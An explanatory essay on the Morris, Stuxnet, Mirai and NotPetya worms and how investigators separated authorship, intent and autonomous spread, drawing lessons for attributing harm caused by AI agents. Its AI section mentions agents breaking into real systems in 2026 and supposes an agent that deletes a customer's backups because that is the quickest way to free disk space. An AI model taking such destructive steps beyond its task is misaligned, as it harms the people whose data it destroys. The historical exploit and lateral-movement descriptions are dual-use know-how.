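# Computer worms that spread further than their authors intended, and what they teach about attributing harm to an AI

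## Four worms and the three questions investigators asked

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between computers, over a network or on removable media such as USB drives, without anyone ordering each copy. Four of the best-documented examples are the Morris worm of 1988, Stuxnet (found in 2010), Mirai (2016) and NotPetya (2017). All four did harm that their makers had not directed step by step, and investigators had to work out afterwards how much of it to attribute to a person. AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, now raise a similar problem.

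### Worms, viruses and botnets

Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped fight the 1988 outbreak, gave definitions of worms and viruses that are still useful. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) wrote that a worm runs independently and can pass a complete working copy of itself to other machines, while a virus is code that adds itself to another program and does nothing until somebody runs that program. GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, distinguished them slightly differently, saying that worms spread on their own while viruses need a person's help, usually unwitting. GAO still called the 1988 program a virus, following popular use, so older accounts of the "Internet virus" are about the Morris worm.

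Stuxnet does not fit GAO's definition neatly, because it spread partly on USB drives that people carried between machines. It still counts as a worm here because "autonomous spread" means copying that needs no further human command once the program is loose, and the people who plugged in the drives did not command it to copy anything.

In 1988, some people wanted to keep the word "worm" for harmless programs, because the first programs called worms, at the Xerox PARC laboratory, did useful work across a network. Spafford objected that intent and effect are too hard to judge to base a name on, and that a program should be named for how it spreads. We therefore can't infer what a program's author wanted from the fact that it is called a worm.

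A worm usually needs an exploit to get into a machine. An exploit is a technique or piece of code that uses a software flaw to gain access. One of the Morris worm's exploits targeted a small program that answered enquiries about a computer's users. The program set aside 512 bytes of memory for input but never checked the input's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote the part of memory that determined what the computer would do next. On one common type of machine, this opened a connection through which the worm could send commands.

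The payload is the part of a malicious program that does something other than spread. NotPetya's payload encrypted files and overwrote the part of the disk that a computer needs in order to start. A worm can also do a lot of damage without a payload. The Morris worm had none, and GAO found that it did not destroy or alter any files, but its copies accumulated on the same machines until they were too busy to do anything else.

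A botnet, unlike a worm, is a set of infected machines under one operator's control. When the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas over Mirai in December 2017, it added that the machines' owners don't know about this control or permit it. The operator usually sends orders from a command server. A worm may build a botnet, but many don't, and botnets can grow in other ways. A command server also doesn't prove that anyone was directing the program. Stuxnet had one, but the computers it most needed to reach were unlikely to have an internet connection. The security company Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) explains that the worm's authors therefore put everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself.

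### The four cases

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted to demonstrate how poor security on computer networks was. He designed the program to spread widely while using little computing time, but it copied itself far more often than he had expected, and machines around the country crashed or froze. The exact number of machines affected is unknown. The usual figure is 6,000, out of some 60,000 computers then on the internet, but it reportedly began as an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines had caught the worm, which somebody then applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000.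 A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The security firm VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet in June 2010, when the worm had been circulating for at least a year. It was designed to sabotage equipment at a particular site by reprogramming the small industrial computers that controlled it, probably to run the equipment outside its safe limits, and to hide the changes from the staff. Symantec placed the target in Iran, and later analysts identified it as the uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers across more than 155 countries, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. The true total was higher, because the count included only machines that could connect to the command servers. Press reports from 2012 onwards attributed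 Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Neither government has publicly accepted responsibility, and no court has convicted anyone of writing or releasing it.

Three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, built Mirai in the summer and autumn of 2016. It took over internet-connected cameras, home routers and digital video recorders and enrolled them in a botnet, which the three used for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of devices send traffic to one target at once until its connection fails. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) put the peak at 600,000 infections. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* lists the best-known victims as the hosting company OVH, the security news site Krebs on Security and Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites by name. In autumn 2016 Jha posted the source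 code on a criminal forum, and other people began to run their own versions. All three creators pleaded guilty in December 2017. A separate defendant later pleaded guilty over the attack on Dyn.

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017 and took its name from Petya, an older extortion program that it resembled. It showed victims a ransom demand, but MITRE's *NotPetya* (2019), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, describes its main purpose as destroying data, with no intention of making the files recoverable. Microsoft (2017) saw it first in Ukraine, on more than 12,500 machines, and then in 64 other countries. Microsoft later counted fewer than 20,000 machines in total, over 70 per cent of them in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. That count relies on data that computers sent to Microsoft, so it probably leaves out many that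 sent nothing. The number of machines is also a poor guide to the cost, which CyberScoop reported at up to $10 billion worldwide. In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House called the attack part of a Kremlin effort to destabilise Ukraine. A US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in October 2020. The indictment alleges that four of them developed components of NotPetya, according to the Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020).

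### Authorship, intent and autonomous spread

Asking who was "responsible" for an outbreak runs together at least three questions:

- Who wrote the program, and who released it? The author and the operator may be the same person, as Morris was, or strangers to each other.
- What did those people intend? An author may have had one aim and an operator another.
- Which infections followed from the program running without further orders?

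Attribution, establishing who or what caused an incident and with what intent, has to answer all three questions, and an invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Vera writes a disk-wiping worm and sells copies online to anyone. Tom buys one and releases it on the network of a freight company that sacked him. The company's bookkeeper also does a dental clinic's accounts on the same laptop. The worm copies itself from the laptop to the clinic, which neither Vera nor Tom had heard of, and wipes the patient records.

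Vera is the author and Tom the operator. Tom meant to ruin his old employer. Vera meant to make money and had no particular victim in mind. Nobody meant to harm the clinic, which lost its files because the worm ran by itself. It is hard to infer one of these answers from another. A draft of the code on Vera's computer would show that she wrote it, but not who picked the freight company. Angry emails from Tom would help prove a motive against the company, but would be irrelevant to the clinic's loss. A record of the worm's jump from the bookkeeper's laptop would explain how the clinic lost its files without showing whether Tom had realised this sort of thing might happen and gone ahead anyway. If he had, a court might well call him reckless, which in law means consciously taking an unjustified risk of harm.

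Suppose instead that the worm only infects machines, and that it wipes a disk only when it receives an order from a command server Tom controls. Tom sees a dental clinic on the list of infected computers and sends the order to all of them anyway. The worm still reached the clinic autonomously, but Tom decided to destroy the records. Investigators therefore have to find out what triggered the damage as well as how the worm spread.

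A real case resembles the invented one. On 21 October 2016, a group that included a minor used a Mirai botnet to attack Sony's PlayStation Network and disrupted Dyn in the process, according to Engadget's *DOJ announces guilty plea for 2016 cyberattack that broke the internet*. Jha, White and Norman had created Mirai, but someone else aimed it at Sony, and the attack also harmed Dyn, which was not the stated target, and everyone who depended on it. The match is not exact, because a flood of traffic disrupted Dyn, not an infection, and the unplanned harm was a side effect of an attack that people had ordered.

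Autonomous spread also differs from unplanned spread, which means infections beyond those the author or operator meant to cause. Morris wanted his worm to travel the network by itself, so he had planned most of its autonomous spread. But he had not planned for how often it would reinfect machines that already had a copy, and once that began, he had no way to call the worm back. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the message arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network.

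Stuxnet and NotPetya were weapons aimed at particular targets, but both also hit others. Symantec described Stuxnet's infections outside the target organisations as "collateral damage" and suggested that the attackers may have accepted them in order to reach the right computer. The security firm ESET located 80 per cent of NotPetya's damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). That fits an attack aimed at Ukraine, but it does not show whether the attackers expected or cared about the other 20 per cent.

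Stuxnet checked for a specific industrial set-up before it sabotaged anything, so most of the computers it reached by accident carried it but were not sabotaged. NotPetya, by contrast, destroyed data far from Ukraine as well. Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems, among others, for about a week. A worm that infects many computers by accident may therefore do much less damage than one that infects fewer.

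In Mirai, the work was split differently again between program and people. Infected devices searched on their own for new devices to infect, which built the botnet, but an operator chose each target and ordered the attack. After Jha published the code, knowing who had written Mirai did little to identify who was behind a given attack. Because worms differ in these ways, comparing an AI incident to "a worm" is of little use without specifying which worm.

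### The question for AI agents

When an AI agent does harm, as agents did in 2026 by breaking into real systems, there are three broad explanations. A person may have directed the harm. A fault, such as a wrong setting or a broken tool, may have caused it. Or the agent may have chosen an action that nobody asked for.

The worm cases cover the first two questions fairly well. They help much less with the third, because a worm follows instructions that somebody wrote. Morris misjudged what his instructions would do on a real network, but he had written them, and anyone with enough patience could work them out from the program. An AI agent, by contrast, works out its steps as it goes, often from a task description of a sentence or two.

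If a company tells an agent to free up disk space and the agent deletes a customer's backups, a log that records only the deletion won't show why. A manager may have told the agent to delete them. Someone may have wrongly labelled the folder as temporary files, and the agent acted on the label. Or the folder may have been labelled correctly, and the agent deleted the backups anyway because that was the quickest way to free the space.

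## What the Morris worm's code showed about its author's plan

On 3 November 1988, the day after the Morris worm appeared, programmers at several American universities began taking it apart without knowing who had written it. They had captured only compiled copies, which contain instructions for a processor rather than source code, so they had to reverse-engineer the worm to find out what it did. They worried first that it might be destroying files, or might have left something behind that would do so later. By the next morning they had learned from the code that it had done neither, but they could tell much less about what its author had been trying to do.

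### Taking the program apart

*With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), by Eichin and Rochlis, who were both on the MIT team, describes the night's work there. On Thursday evening two of their colleagues, Stan Zanarotti and Ted Ts'o, got a copy of the worm from a running machine. The worm's author had scrambled all the text inside it, such as file names, with a simple code, and by 9 pm Ts'o had written a program to unscramble it. After midnight the team divided up the worm's routines and began rewriting each one in C, the programming language the author had used. They also ran the worm on a test machine behind a bridge that separated it from the rest of the network, to watch what it attacked.

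MIT finished reconstructing the worm's code at about 5 am on Friday, and a group at Berkeley finished about four hours later. Seeley (1989), a member of the Berkeley team, writes in *A Tour of the Worm* that their reconstruction was over 3,200 lines of C.

A reconstruction like this can contain mistakes, but Spafford (1988) had three to compare in *The Internet Worm Program*. Two were written independently in C, and the third was in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. They agreed in all but the most minor details. When recompiled, one of the C versions also matched the original program, apart from a few insignificant differences. If the people who reconstructed that version had misread a routine, the recompiled program would probably have differed from the original, and a separate group would have been unlikely to make the same mistake.

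Spafford could therefore be fairly sure that he was looking at the whole program and that nothing destructive was hidden in it. The worm wrote files only while transferring itself to a new machine, and it sent nothing back from infected machines except copies of itself. He concluded that it was "benign in intent", provided that only one version existed. An attacker could have released a harmless version widely and a special one on a few chosen machines, and nobody had coordinated a comparison of copies from different sites. Spafford thought this highly unlikely, but studying a single captured copy could not rule it out.

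### The copying rule

The worm ran only on VAX machines and Sun 3 workstations that used Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system or a close relative. Besides the overflow attack, it exploited a debugging option in a common mail program, sendmail, which let an outsider send commands where the recipient's address should have gone. It also guessed passwords, trying variations on each user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's spelling dictionary. When a guess worked, it tried the same person's accounts on other machines. It also used the lists many machines kept of other machines that could connect without a password. Once any of these methods worked, a 99-line program fetched the rest of the worm and started it.

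The author also had to decide what should happen when a copy arrived on a machine that already had one. The reconstructed code gives this procedure:

1. The new copy tries to infect some other machines and then draws a random number. One time in seven, it skips all the steps below and runs until somebody kills it or restarts the machine. It never listens for later arrivals, so they can't find it.
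2. Otherwise, it tries to connect to port 23357 on its own machine. A port is a numbered channel through which programs reach each other, and an established copy listens on this one during pauses in its other work.
3. If something answers, the two exchange fixed numbers to confirm that both are copies of the worm.
4. Each sends the other a random number and adds the two together. If the sum is even, the new copy must quit. If it is odd, the old copy must quit. This amounts to tossing a coin.
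5. A new copy that wins the toss, or finds nobody listening, starts listening on the port itself.
6. The loser does not stop at once. It first tries the obvious passwords on every account, and then about ten words from the built-in list. In the meantime it goes on infecting other machines.

Spafford thought the author had probably added the one-in-seven exception to defeat decoys, which would explain why it appears in a program that otherwise limits itself. An administrator who understood the procedure could have written a small program that sat on port 23357, gave the right replies and made new copies lose the toss. Because of the exception, one copy in seven would have ignored the decoy.

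The check was also badly built. Eichin and Rochlis found that it went wrong if several copies reached a clean machine within about 5 to 20 seconds of each other. Each copy looked for an established one, found none, and tried to start listening, but only one could have the port. The others got an error, and any copy that hit an error during the check behaved from then on like the one in seven that had skipped it. The check could also fail when several copies arrived together on a machine with an established copy. If the established copy lost the toss to one of them, it closed its connections to the others, which kept running.

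A busy machine made this worse, because two copies could time out before they finished exchanging numbers. Each extra copy slowed the machine further, which made the next check more likely to fail. Orman (2003) points out in the retrospective *The Morris Worm* that the worm therefore became less able to limit itself as infections rose.

The analysts did not quite agree on which of these faults contributed most to the overload. In his later paper on the incident, Spafford called the one-in-seven exception the likely primary cause. Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the errors in the check, which they had also observed in a test set-up. The difference matters for judging the worm's author, because the errors were mistakes in carrying out a plan to limit copies, while the exception was part of the plan and he could have worked out its effect beforehand. None of the analysts measured how many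 surplus copies each fault produced.

Infected machines filled up quickly. Seeley logged the worm's effect on the main computer science machine at the University of Utah, where an average of 0.5 to 2 jobs were normally waiting for the processor at that time of the evening. Seventy-seven minutes after the worm arrived, the machine reached its limit of 100 running processes and became unusable. An administrator killed the copies, but 21 minutes later new infections had pushed the average to 27, and he soon shut the machine down.

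### Why a smaller fraction would not have saved it

Simple arithmetic shows how much trouble the exception could cause by itself. The calculation is idealised and does not model the real outbreak. It assumes that the check works perfectly whenever a copy takes part in it, and that the losing copy quits immediately.

Suppose a machine already has one copy and *k* more arrive. An arrival that takes part in the check leaves the total unchanged, because either it or the old copy quits, while one that skips the check adds a copy. On average, *k* arrivals therefore add *k*/7 copies, so 35 arrivals add about 5.

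Real machines could face many more attempts than that. Spafford reported that one physics machine at the University of Chicago logged over 225 infection attempts from machines at Cornell between midnight and 7.30 am. If 225 copies had got in, about 32 would have stayed.

If the author had chosen one in seventy, 35 arrivals would have left half an extra copy on average, and it would have taken 350 arrivals to leave 5. This would not have solved the problem, because arrivals rise with the number of copies already running, each of which sends out more.

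Suppose every machine in a closed network has one copy of the worm, and each copy puts seven new copies an hour on machines in that network (an invented figure that keeps the sums easy). If one in seven new copies stays even though the machine already has a copy, each copy adds one lasting copy an hour. The average number per machine then doubles every hour and passes 100 in just under seven hours. If one in seventy stays, the number grows by 10 per cent an hour and passes 100 after about two days. The smaller fraction slows the growth but doesn't stop it until the machines can't run any more copies.

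Actual copies would not have kept up a steady rate. Each one kept a list of the machines it had infected and skipped them for up to 12 hours. But a new copy started with an empty list, so it could attack the same machines again. To cap the total, the author would have needed something like a date after which every copy stopped, which the worm lacked.

A slower build-up would also have delayed the response, because administrators noticed the worm mainly by how much it slowed their machines. A version that took two days to overload them could have spread for longer before anyone investigated.

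Nobody counted how many machines the worm reached. The usual figure of 6,000, extrapolated from MIT, goes back to an interview that two MIT managers gave a Boston television crew on Thursday evening. Eichin and Rochlis call the infection rate behind it "a pure guess", though one that seemed reasonable at the time. Some reporters explained how the figure was derived, but many wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. Spafford first estimated that the worm had infected under 5 per cent of the internet's machines, which would be fewer than 3,000. Fifteen years later, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, he gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000, based on other people's estimates.

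### What the code suggested about intent

The clearest evidence about the author's intent is what the worm did not do. Seeley found that it left existing files alone, planted no programs for users to run by accident, and did not send the passwords it guessed to anyone. Spafford added that an author with this much skill could easily have included destructive commands. Unless the author released the worm too early, he appears not to have intended any explicit, immediate damage.

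It is harder to tell whether the worm's author deliberately limited what it could do. The worm treated root, the administrator account that controls everything on a Unix machine, like any other account, even if it guessed the password. Someone suggested to Spafford that this was deliberate. Spafford did not believe it, because he thought the author would have exploited root if the idea had occurred to him.

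The overflow attack worked only on VAX machines, which raises a similar puzzle. At Spafford's request, three graduate students at Purdue wrote a version for Sun machines in under three hours. The worm's author may not have known how to do the same, or he may not have bothered. Code alone doesn't reveal whether its author left something out because of restraint, ignorance or haste.

The author's efforts to hide the worm are clearer. The worm took the name of an ordinary Unix program so that it would not stand out in a list of running programs. It deleted its files from the disk after reading them into memory. About every three minutes it replaced itself with a new process, which made it harder to track. It also prevented a crash from leaving the usual memory dump, which would have helped anyone studying it. Spafford had no doubt that the author wanted to make analysis as difficult as possible.

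Secrecy does not prove malice. Someone who wanted to see how far a harmless worm could travel would also have had to hide it, since administrators would have removed it as soon as they saw it. The author also hid the worm unevenly, leaving readable names on some routines, including one called "cracksome" that chose how to break into accounts. Eichin and Rochlis were astonished by this and took it as some support for the idea that he had released the worm before it was ready.

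One routine in the worm could have been meant as either a prank or a measurement. About one time in fifteen, the worm tried to send a single byte to a particular computer at Berkeley, but a programming mistake kept it from ever sending anything. Spafford suggested that the author might have wanted to throw suspicion on Berkeley, or might have planned to run a program there that recorded where each byte came from. Such a program would have given him a rough list of the machines the worm had reached, as an experimenter would want, but nobody found one. The MIT team at first thought they could see the Berkeley computer replying, until one of them checked recorded network traffic and found nothing unusual.

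The worm's loading program also had room for 20 files but carried only three. This led to speculation that the author was planning a larger version, perhaps with a virus in it, and Spafford noted in 2003 that nobody had ever publicly explained the spare room. The extra slots may instead have been meant for adding more types of computer. Eichin and Rochlis found that the author could have made the worm run on another type just by starting it with one more file, which each copy would then have passed on.

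These details allow two main readings. The worm may have been an experiment that went wrong, whose author wanted it to spread quietly and do no harm but misjudged how fast copies would pile up. Or it may have been a deliberate intrusion whose author took too little care to limit it. Orman left the choice open, describing the event as either the internet's first experiment with mobile programs or a new entry in the history of computer vandalism.

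Both readings accept that the author meant the worm to enter other people's computers without permission. Spafford thought the code left no question that the worm's author had designed it to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to stop. An accidental release was also unlikely, because starting the worm took a complicated set of instructions. Mail records at Cornell also suggest that the release was deliberate. According to Eichin and Rochlis, an analyst at the National Computer Security Center found that somebody at Cornell had been testing the sendmail attack since 19 October, two weeks before the outbreak.

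Readings differ on how much the author cared about the load on those computers. Spafford reasoned that the author either did not understand how the worm would multiply or did not care, and he took the limit as a sign of a lack of understanding. This is plausible, since someone indifferent to the load would have had less reason to write a limit. But a limit would also have helped the worm stay hidden, so it does not show that the author was worried about the machines' owners. Spafford also noticed that each copy tried passwords and target machines in a random order, so several copies on one machine would together get through more of them. The author seems to have expected some duplication and made use of it.

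The one-in-seven exception is the most informative line of code on this point, because it was deliberate. If Spafford was right about the decoy, the author had realised that a strict limit would make the worm easier to kill, so he loosened the limit. He had therefore thought about several copies running on one machine. The code doesn't show whether he had worked out how quickly the copies would multiply.

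Spafford was more cautious about motive in his later paper. He still saw no sign that the worm's author had meant to destroy anything, but he wrote that nobody could know the motive from the decompiled code and its effects. He was puzzled that so many people defended the worm as a harmless experiment or a demonstration of poor security before its author had explained himself. He quoted a colleague, Rick Adams, who had remarked that the author might have written it to impress the actress Jodie Foster, as the man who shot President Reagan in 1981 had hoped to do.

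The captured copies also lacked the comments that programmers often write in their source code to explain what a part is for, because a compiler discards them. The teams at Berkeley and MIT therefore could not have recovered any comments from the worm. By the time Spafford wrote his later paper, the press had named Robert Morris as the author and Cornell had held an inquiry. According to Spafford, the inquiry's report found that comments in Morris's code suggested "even more sinister possibilities" than an attempt to clog the internet.

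## What NotPetya's code showed about its spread beyond Ukraine

Like the programmers who took the Morris worm apart, the analysts who studied NotPetya in June 2017 had to work out what a compiled program did. They also got log files from the server that had delivered NotPetya to its first victims. The code and logs explain fairly well how it spread from Ukrainian offices to companies in dozens of other countries, but they are much less useful for deciding whether the attackers expected it to spread that far.

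### The route into company networks

NotPetya entered companies' networks through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies use to deal with the Ukrainian tax authorities. Cisco Talos, the security research group that examined M.E.Doc's server, reported in *The MeDoc Connection* that 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used the program, as did multinational companies with operations in Ukraine.

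The attackers had been tampering with M.E.Doc for at least ten weeks. They hid a backdoor (code that gave them remote control of a computer) in one of its components. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) found it in three official updates, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The backdoor collected the official registration number of every organisation whose accounts were on the machine. It sent these numbers out with M.E.Doc's routine update checks, and could receive programs in reply and run them.

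On 27 June somebody logged in to M.E.Doc's update server with an administrator's stolen password and redirected its traffic to an outside computer, which apparently sent NotPetya to the machines with the backdoor. The redirection lasted from about 9.12 am to 12.31 pm, Greenwich time. Cisco Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside that period. The attackers then restored the server's settings, and that evening somebody wiped the outside computer.

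Once NotPetya was running on one machine, it copied itself to others on the same network in two ways. It took passwords from the machine's memory and used them with ordinary Windows administration tools, much as a company's IT staff would install software remotely. It also carried two exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance, for flaws in the way Windows shares files. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, traces these exploits to the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published them in April 2017.

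Microsoft had already issued a patch for the flaws, but the passwords also worked on patched machines. A company that had installed every update could still have lost most of its computers if the first infected machine held a password that worked on the others.

NotPetya then ran its payload and scheduled a restart within about an hour. After the restart, it encrypted more data while showing a screen that looked like Windows checking the disk for errors. It then displayed a ransom demand for $300 in bitcoin.

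### Why paying could not restore the files

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that its operator can sell the victim the key. NotPetya's ransom screen showed an "installation ID", which the victim was supposed to send in after paying. In a working scheme, the operator would use an ID like this to find that victim's key.

Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* reported that the ID on NotPetya's screen was random data. The ID had no connection with the decryption key, so the attackers could not have used it to recover the files of a victim who paid.

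Analysts found other obstacles too. In a report published three days after the outbreak, ESET (2017) noted that the key contained characters that the ransom screen would not accept, so victims could not have typed it in. CERT-EU's *Petya-Like Malware Campaign* (2017), an advisory from the team that protects the EU institutions' computers, reported that the program erased 24 sectors near the start of the disk. The email provider had also closed the account that victims were told to write to. This made payment even more pointless, but it was the provider's decision, so it is not evidence of what the attackers planned.

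These findings changed what people thought the attackers wanted. The day after the outbreak, Suiche argued in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* that the ransom note was a lure for the media. A wiper is a program meant to destroy data, so if NotPetya was one, its operators were probably after sabotage rather than money.

But a criminal who botched the key system by mistake would have produced ransomware that was just as useless. Threatpost reported that Suiche himself described a bug in the encryption code. In the same webinar, the Kaspersky researcher Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade called NotPetya a sabotage attack but left it to others to speculate about whether this was intentional. WannaCry, a worm that had spread around the world a month earlier, shows that the doubt was reasonable. Halstead and Righetti note that its operators also couldn't match a payment to a particular computer,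 but still think it was meant to raise money for North Korea.

ESET found that NotPetya encrypted a very similar list of file types to KillDisk, a wiper that a group ESET calls TeleBots used in Ukraine in December 2016. In one wave of those attacks, the group asked for 222 bitcoins, then about $250,000, which suggests it did not expect to be paid. Cisco Talos had also seen attackers in Ukraine try a wiper earlier in 2017 and switch to ransomware when security software blocked it.

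The attackers had also been able to run any program they liked on computers at a large share of Ukrainian businesses through M.E.Doc, but they used it so openly that people discovered the backdoor and they lost that access. Anyone interested in money would probably not have traded it for a chance at $300 per computer. This and the random ID together make a good case for sabotage, which the ID alone would not have done.

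### How it chose its next machines

NotPetya searched the networks that an infected machine was already connected to, not the internet at large. Cisco Talos (2017) found no component for scanning outside addresses, which WannaCry had, and ESET found that NotPetya used EternalBlue only against addresses on the local network.

Gofman, a security researcher at Microsoft, studied the program's network traffic, and CERT-EU's advisory covers some of the same ground. Between them they describe three ways of finding targets:

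- It asked Windows for a list of the computers visible on the network.
- It tried the addresses next to its own, in a block of about 250.
- It looked for a domain controller, a server that manages logins for a whole organisation. If it could reach one, it asked which ranges of addresses the server handed out to other machines, and then searched those ranges as well.

The accounts differ on some details. CERT-EU says the program used the domain controller's information only when it was running on that server, and tried the exploits before the passwords. Gofman says it queried the server from other machines, and tried the exploits only if the passwords failed. Gofman's later analysis is probably more reliable, because CERT-EU wrote within two days of the outbreak and relied on other people's early reports. Either way, the program searched only networks that the infected machine could already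 reach.

Those networks often crossed borders. Many companies connect their offices with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted internet link that lets distant computers communicate as if they were in the same building. A program searching internal addresses may treat a computer in Copenhagen the same as one in Kyiv. ESET found that the affected companies in other countries had VPN connections to branches or business partners in Ukraine.

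These links could also explain how NotPetya reached some victims that did not use M.E.Doc, since a partner that used it could have infected them. CERT-EU suspected that NotPetya had other ways in, and mentioned a claim that a tampered website had also distributed it, but found no firm technical details to support this. Cisco Talos examined the server and concluded that all the initial installations had come through M.E.Doc.

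### How it reached Maersk

The shipping company Maersk is the best-known example. Halstead and Righetti, citing the journalist Andy Greenberg, report that Maersk's Ukrainian operation had M.E.Doc on a single computer. That was enough for NotPetya to get in. The program could then collect passwords from that computer, find other machines on the company's network and repeat the process from each one, until it was destroying data in offices that had nothing to do with Ukrainian tax.

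NotPetya came close to wiping all of Maersk's data. One backup domain controller, in Ghana, was not infected because of a power cut shortly before NotPetya arrived.

If the computer with M.E.Doc had been on a separate network, the damage would probably have been limited to a small part of the company. Cisco Talos later recommended this kind of separation to anyone with systems in Ukraine. How far NotPetya spread therefore depended heavily on how its victims had set up their networks, which its authors did not control and may not have known much about.

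### Whether the attackers expected the foreign damage

The attackers may have misjudged how far NotPetya would spread, foreseen the foreign damage and not cared, or wanted it. They could also have had different attitudes to different victims. For instance, they might have wanted to hurt foreign companies in Ukraine without expecting to shut down those companies' offices elsewhere.

ESET favoured the first explanation. In its June 2017 report on TeleBots, ESET wrote that the attackers had apparently "underestimated" the malware's ability to spread, and that it "went out of control". ESET (2018) later called the infections of large companies worldwide "most probably" unintended collateral damage. ESET had no messages or plans from the attackers to support this. The 2017 report goes on to describe a second backdoor on M.E.Doc's server, which is evidence of how the attackers delivered the program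 but not of what they expected it to do next.

The design gives the theory some support. NotPetya started from a Ukrainian tax program and searched only connected networks for new targets, both odd choices for a worldwide attack. It also hit companies in Russia, which its operators are unlikely to have wanted if they were Russian military officers, as a US indictment alleges.

An earlier attack may have misled the attackers as well. On 18 May 2017, ransomware known as XData spread through M.E.Doc and then used stolen passwords to move around company networks, as NotPetya later did. It infected few organisations, mostly in Ukraine. ESET suggested this was because the makers of M.E.Doc had released a clean update the day before, which the attackers may not have expected, so most users no longer had the backdoor. If the attackers thought XData had stayed small because such worms don't spread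 far, they would have underestimated how far NotPetya would spread. This is a guess, though, and ESET also considered that XData might have been a test.

NotPetya's creators could have misjudged how far it would spread even though Gofman called its methods of spreading "sophisticated and well tested". Someone can test a worm thoroughly on a laboratory network without learning how many multinational companies have connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks.

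The case that the attackers foresaw the damage rests largely on the registration numbers that the backdoor collected along with organisations' names. ESET pointed out that these numbers let the attackers identify exactly which organisation was using a compromised copy of M.E.Doc. An attacker who looked through the list could have spotted the Ukrainian branch of a foreign company and realised that it might have links abroad. The backdoor sent the numbers with its requests for instructions, so the attackers could probably have withheld NotPetya from selected organisations.

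Nobody has shown that the attackers checked which organisations would receive NotPetya. The outside computer might have held records of which ones did and whether the attackers excluded any, but somebody wiped it. Cisco Talos could not recover the altered settings on M.E.Doc's own server either.

NotPetya's authors also seem not to have added any check to keep it in Ukraine. None of the technical analyses describes one that looked at a computer's country or language. The authors could make the program behave differently on different machines. Cisco Talos found that NotPetya wiped the first ten sectors of the disk if Kaspersky's antivirus software was running. A check on the language setting would have missed some machines, but it might have spared many foreign offices. Its absence suggests that avoiding foreign damage was not a priority, though it doesn't show that the authors had thought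 about the question.

Cisco Talos gives some support to the third explanation, that the attackers wanted the foreign damage. It concluded that the targets were Ukraine and organisations that "chose to conduct business with Ukraine". The choice of M.E.Doc doesn't show which group the attackers had in mind. It would have been a good way to punish organisations that did business with Ukraine, because they needed to deal with the Ukrainian tax system, but it was also a good way to reach purely Ukrainian businesses.

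A month before NotPetya, WannaCry had shown how quickly a worm could spread by searching the internet for machines vulnerable to EternalBlue. NotPetya used the same exploit, but only on local networks. Its creators therefore probably weren't trying to cause as much foreign damage as possible, though they may still have wanted to hurt companies that traded with Ukraine.

It is harder to tell whether the attackers misjudged the spread or were indifferent to it. They had enough information to predict at least some foreign infections, and the program had no apparent safeguard against them, but the scale may still have surprised them. If they expected to disrupt a few foreign branches and ended up disabling global companies, they both accepted some harm and misjudged how much there would be. Investigators would need the attackers' plans, messages or testimony to find out what they expected.

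### The GovAI estimates

Halstead and Righetti judge more firmly that NotPetya's authors designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. They also think a substantial fraction of the economic damage may have been accidental. Their main evidence is that NotPetya used EternalBlue only within networks. They argue that the authors could easily have let it spread between networks, as WannaCry did.

This is reasonable evidence that the authors held back from a worldwide outbreak. It is weaker evidence that they tried to confine the damage to Ukraine, because the limit they set was the edge of a connected network, wherever that was. They may also have avoided the internet to escape notice, since a machine that scans huge numbers of outside addresses attracts attention. Cisco Talos found that they had altered a leaked tool so that existing scanners would miss it. But secrecy can't have mattered for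 long, because the program began disabling computers within an hour.

The GovAI report puts the total damage at about $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti traced the widely quoted $10 billion figure to Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, and found that no public calculation supports it. They therefore rely mostly on research by Crosignani and colleagues, who identified eight companies outside Ukraine that NotPetya had hit directly. Those companies reported losses of $1.8 billion. The researchers compared the companies' customers with similar firms that had no such supplier, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion, bringing the total to $9.1 billion in 2017 prices.

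The total may be too high, because some of the lost sales went to competitors or were just delayed. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti's second method, which starts from a Ukrainian minister's estimate of the national cost, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide.

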